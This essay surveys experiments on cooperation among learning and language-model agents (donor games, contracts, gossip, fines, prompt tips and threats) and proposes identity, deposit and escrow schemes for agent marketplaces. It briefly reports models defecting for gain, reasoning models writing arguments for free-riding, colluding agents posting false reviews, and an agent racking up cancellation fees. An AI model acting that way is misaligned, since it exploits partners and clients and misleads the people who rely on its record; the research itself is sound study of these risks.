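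### Punishment as a bounty

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) simulated groups of five agents that learned to play the Prisoner's Dilemma by trial and error. In each of 2,000 episodes, every agent played at least ten rounds with a partner. Cooperating raised an agent's public reputation by one point, and defecting lowered it by one.

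When the agents had only reputations and past moves to go by, they all ended up defecting. This is probably because agents act almost at random early in training, so a good reputation gains them nothing, while cooperating loses them points. They learn to defect before any of them has learned to treat reputable partners better. As in a Stag Hunt, cooperating would have benefited an agent only if enough others had cooperated too.

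The researchers then added punishment, which took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from its target. An agent that punished a defector got back 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

When punishing left the punisher with a net loss, no group learned to cooperate, even when agents could choose partners by reputation, because each agent did better by leaving the punishing to others. When the punisher made a net gain, every group learned to cooperate. Punishment therefore worked as a bounty, which somebody has to fund because the offender loses only 3 points while the punisher receives 12. The program also decided which punishments were deserved, which is the hard part when vehicles merge.

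Groups in which bystanders punished cooperated more than groups in which agents punished their own partners. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated most but earned the least, so a regulator who measured only cooperation would have chosen the system that left agents worst off. The two agents lose 1 point in total when a defector is punished and 13 when a cooperator is punished, and groups with bystander punishment never completely stopped punishing cooperators.

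Reputation did help agents choose partners. Those that could choose learned to pick cooperators nearly every time, which raised cooperation a little further in groups with direct punishment. Customers can likewise choose which software agent to hire, although a car can't choose which vehicles merge from a ramp.

### Agents that can't tell which game they are in

*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect from reputation alone. In each game, two agents from a pool of ten each had 4 coins to keep or pay into a pot. The program multiplied the pot and split it equally between them.

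With a multiplier of 1.5, two agents end up with 6 coins each if both contribute and 4 each if neither does. If only one contributes, it ends up with 3 and the other with 7, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With a multiplier of 3.5, an agent does better by contributing, whatever the other does.

In some runs, each agent saw the multiplier with a random error, with a standard deviation of 2. That is enough to make a dilemma look like a game in which contributing always pays, or never does. Reputations followed the stern-judging rule, under which an agent earns a good label by helping the good and refusing the bad. These are the average rates of contributing over 20 runs:

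| What the agents had | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact multiplier | 78% | 98% |
| Noisy multiplier | 16% | 40% |
| Noisy multiplier and reputations | 33% | 65% |
| Noisy multiplier and a changed reward | 45% | 78% |
| Noisy multiplier, reputations and a changed reward | 49% | 83% |

The changed reward depended mostly on what an agent would have earned by playing against a copy of itself. It helped more than reputation did, and adding reputation to it helped only slightly. But when the multiplier was 0.5, which means contributing leaves both agents worse off, the changed reward also raised the contribution rate from 9% to 31%.

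Orzan and colleagues note that an earlier study by Anastassacos and others found reputation alone insufficient in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They attribute the difference partly to the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which were closer together in their game. So even among simple learning agents, the value of a reputation score depends on details of the game that a designer may not know in advance.

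### Language models in the donor game

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text, and an agent built on one acts by writing its decisions. The agent can read the rules of a game instead of discovering them by trial and error, so it could in principle infer from the start why a good reputation is worth having.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents running on the same model play a version of Nowak and Sigmund's donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. A donor decided how many to give away, and the recipient got twice that number. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that agent's partner had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies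 after reading those of the survivors.

Over ten such generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, groups on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and groups on GPT-4o became less generous. Even the Claude groups succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups fail when their initial generosity is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

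In another version, agents could give up units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini did so in 14% of encounters, and its groups became much poorer. Claude's groups became richer, but Claude punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The paper's design implies about 7,200 encounters across five runs, so Claude punished roughly four times. Either the possibility of punishment alone kept the agents generous, or much of the improvement was luck.

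### Reputation against contracts

Those models are now old, and most of the newer ones researchers have tested defect when nothing stops them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, telling each to maximise its own points. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. In one-off games, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and lost points to the others by doing so.

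The researchers then added mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile. In the results below, 0% means the agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% |
| Reputation, long version | New partners each round, with their records and those of their past partners | 23% |
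| Reputation, short version | New partners each round, with their own records only | 32% |
| Repetition | The same partners each round | 59% |
| Mediation | A program that agents can let play for them, under a rule they all know | 70% |
| Contracts | Agreed payments that depend on what each agent does | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among agents that play rationally. In practice, reputation produced far less cooperation than the others. It did worse with more information about past partners and with a higher chance of further rounds, although in theory agents with a longer future should care more about their records.

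The models almost always defected against partners that had just defected, as they should. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which is the most awkward result for a reputation system. Part of this gap may reflect a decline in cooperation over time, since agents lack a history only in the first round. If the preference is real, though, an agent would be better off with no record than with a good one, and would gain by changing its name after every job.

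The mechanism that worked best also varied by model. Under the short version of reputation, the small model Qwen3-30B gained 40% of what was possible, and Gemini without reasoning gained only 20%. With contracts, the same Gemini version gained 114% and Claude gained 56%. Gains above 100% are possible because contracts can transfer points between agents. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

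In another simulation, users switched to whichever model earned most. Cooperation rose to between 90% and 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. There was no sensible way to run this test for reputation, so it is unknown whether competition between models would make reputation work better or ruin it.

### What gossip adds

Reputation did much better in experiments by Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Agents played a donation game with changing partners, and after each decision the recipient could post a public comment about the donor, in one of five tones. Future partners could read the comments. These are the shares of decisions in which agents helped, averaged over five runs:

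| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Written comments worked better than bare scores. When the researchers replaced the comments with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told what the numbers meant, and even then several models did worse. Unlike a 0, a comment can show that a refusal was justified.

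This success is hard to reconcile with the weak results in *CoopEval*. The games differed, and Zhu and colleagues' agents gave future rewards much more weight. Each of their groups also appears to have run on a single model, so its members probably interpreted comments similarly. Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models, which is closer to an open market. The gossip runs were also short. Judging by the scores, each agent made only four decisions as a donor, though the game was supposed to have no end.

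When the agents knew that the game would end, most of the reasoning models refused to help, even when agents could gossip about each other. This is rational because nobody can reward help given in the last round. Agents therefore have no reason to help in that round, which removes the reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first. *SODE* (2026) also found that reasoning models respond more selectively to a partner's reputation than models that merely follow instructions. A reputation system may therefore suit capable agents better, provided that they expect to keep the same name, since an agent about to drop its name has no more reason to help than one in the last round.

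Zhu and colleagues also tested false reviews. They added two agents that always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two liars, because they compared the comments with their own experience and learned to distrust them. This is encouraging, but there were only two liars, and they kept the same names throughout.

### Fining one another

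Costly punishment has worked poorly among language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that in laboratory games where people pay into a common pot, letting them fine one another raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. In the paper's experiments, contributions fell slightly when language models had the same option. Agents that contributed more received more fines, and being fined in one round had almost no bearing on whether an agent fined others in the next.

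*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group whose members could reward and fine one another and a group whose members could not. Imposing a fine cost an agent one token. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), older models contributed 69% to 94%, while reasoning models such as o1 and o3 contributed 27% to 63% and wrote out arguments for free-riding.

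Zhu and colleagues dispute the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. They argue that reasoning models follow incentives more closely, so they defect when defecting benefits them and cooperate when reputation makes cooperating the better option. Their results and Tewolde and colleagues' results with contracts both fit this view. Whoever designs the incentives therefore has to get them right, because a capable agent will find the case where they fail.

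### Does it help to promise a model money?

Some users offer a chatbot a tip for a good answer or threaten to punish it for a wrong one. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when threatened. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models with 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, asking each question 25 times with each prompt. The prompts offered $1,000 or a trillion dollars, or threatened to punch the model, report it to HR, shut it down or kick a puppy.

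These threats and rewards had no meaningful overall effect. Each set of questions was used for 40 comparisons with the plain prompt. Only 5 differences were statistically significant on science and 10 on engineering, and all but one of those involved two Gemini models. The largest improvement was almost 10 percentage points, for one model given a story about a mother with cancer and a billion-dollar reward. The shutdown threat was written as a forwarded email, and some models did worse because they discussed the email instead of answering the question.

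Accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by up to 36 percentage points. But if a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts will differ by at least that much about once in 65 comparisons by chance. The science questions gave thousands of comparisons, so these swings are weak evidence that a threat helps with particular questions.

Later tests had similar results. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that promising a model money improved its performance on one task and worsened it on another, with no pattern. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B rated its own motivation at 85 when promised money and 86 when threatened with punishment, up from 81, but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01 and 4.99 respectively. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of identical writing tasks,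 where success on one would lead to an outcome the model ranked higher, such as more lives saved. It reports a gap between what the models prefer and how they perform.

Yet in the games, models responded strongly to payoffs that were also just words in a prompt. This is probably because a payoff in a game changes which choice is best, whereas a tip for a correct answer doesn't change which answer is correct. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found a similar difference. Telling a model that it would be graded on a goal it already had made almost no difference, but subtracting an expected penalty from its score in a bargaining task changed its behaviour. Incentives in a prompt seem to affect a model's choices but hardly affect its effort, much as a fine could influence Waymo's decisions but not its software's ability to recognise cones.

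### Who pays when the agent misbehaves?

A tip promised to a model never arrives, because the model has no account to receive it, and nothing inside the model changes when the conversation ends. A reward in training does change the model, as it does with driving software, and a fine takes money from the company that uses the agent.

Vallinder and Hughes imagine an agent that books many restaurant tables for one customer and cancels most of them at the last minute. If it books ten tables and cancels nine, and each restaurant charges $20 for a late cancellation, the bill is $180. The agent might well take the charges into account if its instructions tell it to keep the customer's costs down. If its instructions don't say this, the company that runs it will want to change them once the bills arrive.

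But that company often rents its model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The company can rewrite the instructions, limit the agent to two bookings or switch to another model. Usually only the developer can retrain the model, which would correct the habit for every company that uses it. Robotaxi companies mostly control both the service and the driving software, but when a model is rented, liability may have to apply to both the company and the developer.

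The restaurants also need to know whom to charge.

### Giving software agents a name

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that running copies of an AI system carry identifiers, which could link to information such as who developed the system and what incidents it has been involved in. A restaurant could then refuse bookings from agents without an identifier, or trace a troublesome agent to somebody who could stop it. The identifier works like a number plate only if someone checks who is behind it.

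ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain published in 2025, is more open. A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single company controls. The standard describes three public registries. The first lists each agent with a number and a link to its description, the second collects feedback from the agent's clients, and the third records outsiders' checks of the agent's work. Agents from different companies could then find and assess one another without belonging to the same marketplace.

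The registry makes old reviews hard to alter, but they can still be false. The proposal warns that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputations of fake agents, and it leaves others to decide which reviewers to trust. The registry's entries are also transferable, so the owner of a well-reviewed agent could sell its entry to someone with worse intentions.

This danger is realistic because it already exists in marketplaces for people. Sellers on Amazon have bought five-star reviews through Facebook groups, and the United States has banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews since October 2024. A language model can write reviews much faster than a person can, producing thousands in an hour, each in a different style.

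### What survives a change of name

A software agent differs from a robotaxi in almost every respect that made a driving record workable:

| | Robotaxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A number plate | An account or key that may cost nothing |
| Responsible party | A licensed operator | Possibly unknown |
| Location | A street where police can stop it | A server that may be in another country |
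| Making another | Buying a car | Copying a file or opening an account |
| Changing the software | Usually days or weeks for a fleet | Minutes, by choosing another model |

Software agents can build a track record faster than cars. One that handles 1,000 jobs a day would reach the 435 observations needed to tell a 5% failure rate from a 10% one in under half a day. But a cheat can fake a record just as fast. Suppose a new identity costs $1 and each fake job costs a cent in fees. Then 435 perfect reviews cost $5.35, and any fraud that brings in more than that covers the cost of a new reputation. Making newcomers wait to be trusted would reduce the profit, but it would also delay every honest newcomer.

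An agent's score can also remain after the agent itself has changed. An owner can keep the name but replace the model behind it with a cheaper one, and the experiments show that two models can behave very differently under the same rules. Reviews could list the model that did each job, but they would miss a change in the owner's private instructions. Conversely, thousands of unrelated companies may use the same model, so a fault in one company's agent suggests that the others may have it too.

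Payment held by a third party is the incentive least affected by these problems. If a marketplace keeps the client's money until somebody has checked the work, it matters little whether the agent has a new name. The check must happen before any harm does, and it must be cheap and reliable, which is easier for a restaurant booking than for legal advice.

A deposit can cover harm that appears later. If an agent could gain $200 by cheating and has an even chance of getting caught, Becker's condition requires a deposit of more than $400. Changing names doesn't help an agent cheat, because each new name needs a new deposit. But large deposits would keep out small developers, just as demanding proof about deaths would keep out small robotaxi companies.

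Contracts and mediation, the two mechanisms that worked best in Tewolde and colleagues' tests, also still work if the marketplace can enforce them, either by moving money according to the agreed rule or by running the mediator's program itself. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability* describes a related proposal by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which one program monitors a market for signs of collusion and another imposes penalties that increase with each step. Such penalties can affect an agent only through something the marketplace controls, such as the agent's deposit, pending payments or access.

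Direct reciprocity requires less identifying information, because two agents can recognise each other by their cryptographic keys without revealing their owners. An agent that changes its key loses the relationship, which protects regular partners. In the tests, repeated interaction recovered 59% of the possible gain. Direct reciprocity does not protect a client who hires an agent only once.

Public reputation works only where a name is hard to replace. A marketplace could require each agent to belong to a registered company, treat all of that company's agents as one party, and keep the company's record when it changes models. The same rule suits robotaxi fleets and is easier to apply to them, because the state already registers cars and licenses their operators. A marketplace for agents would have to check every company itself, and it has a financial incentive to admit them because it earns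 a commission from those it lets in.
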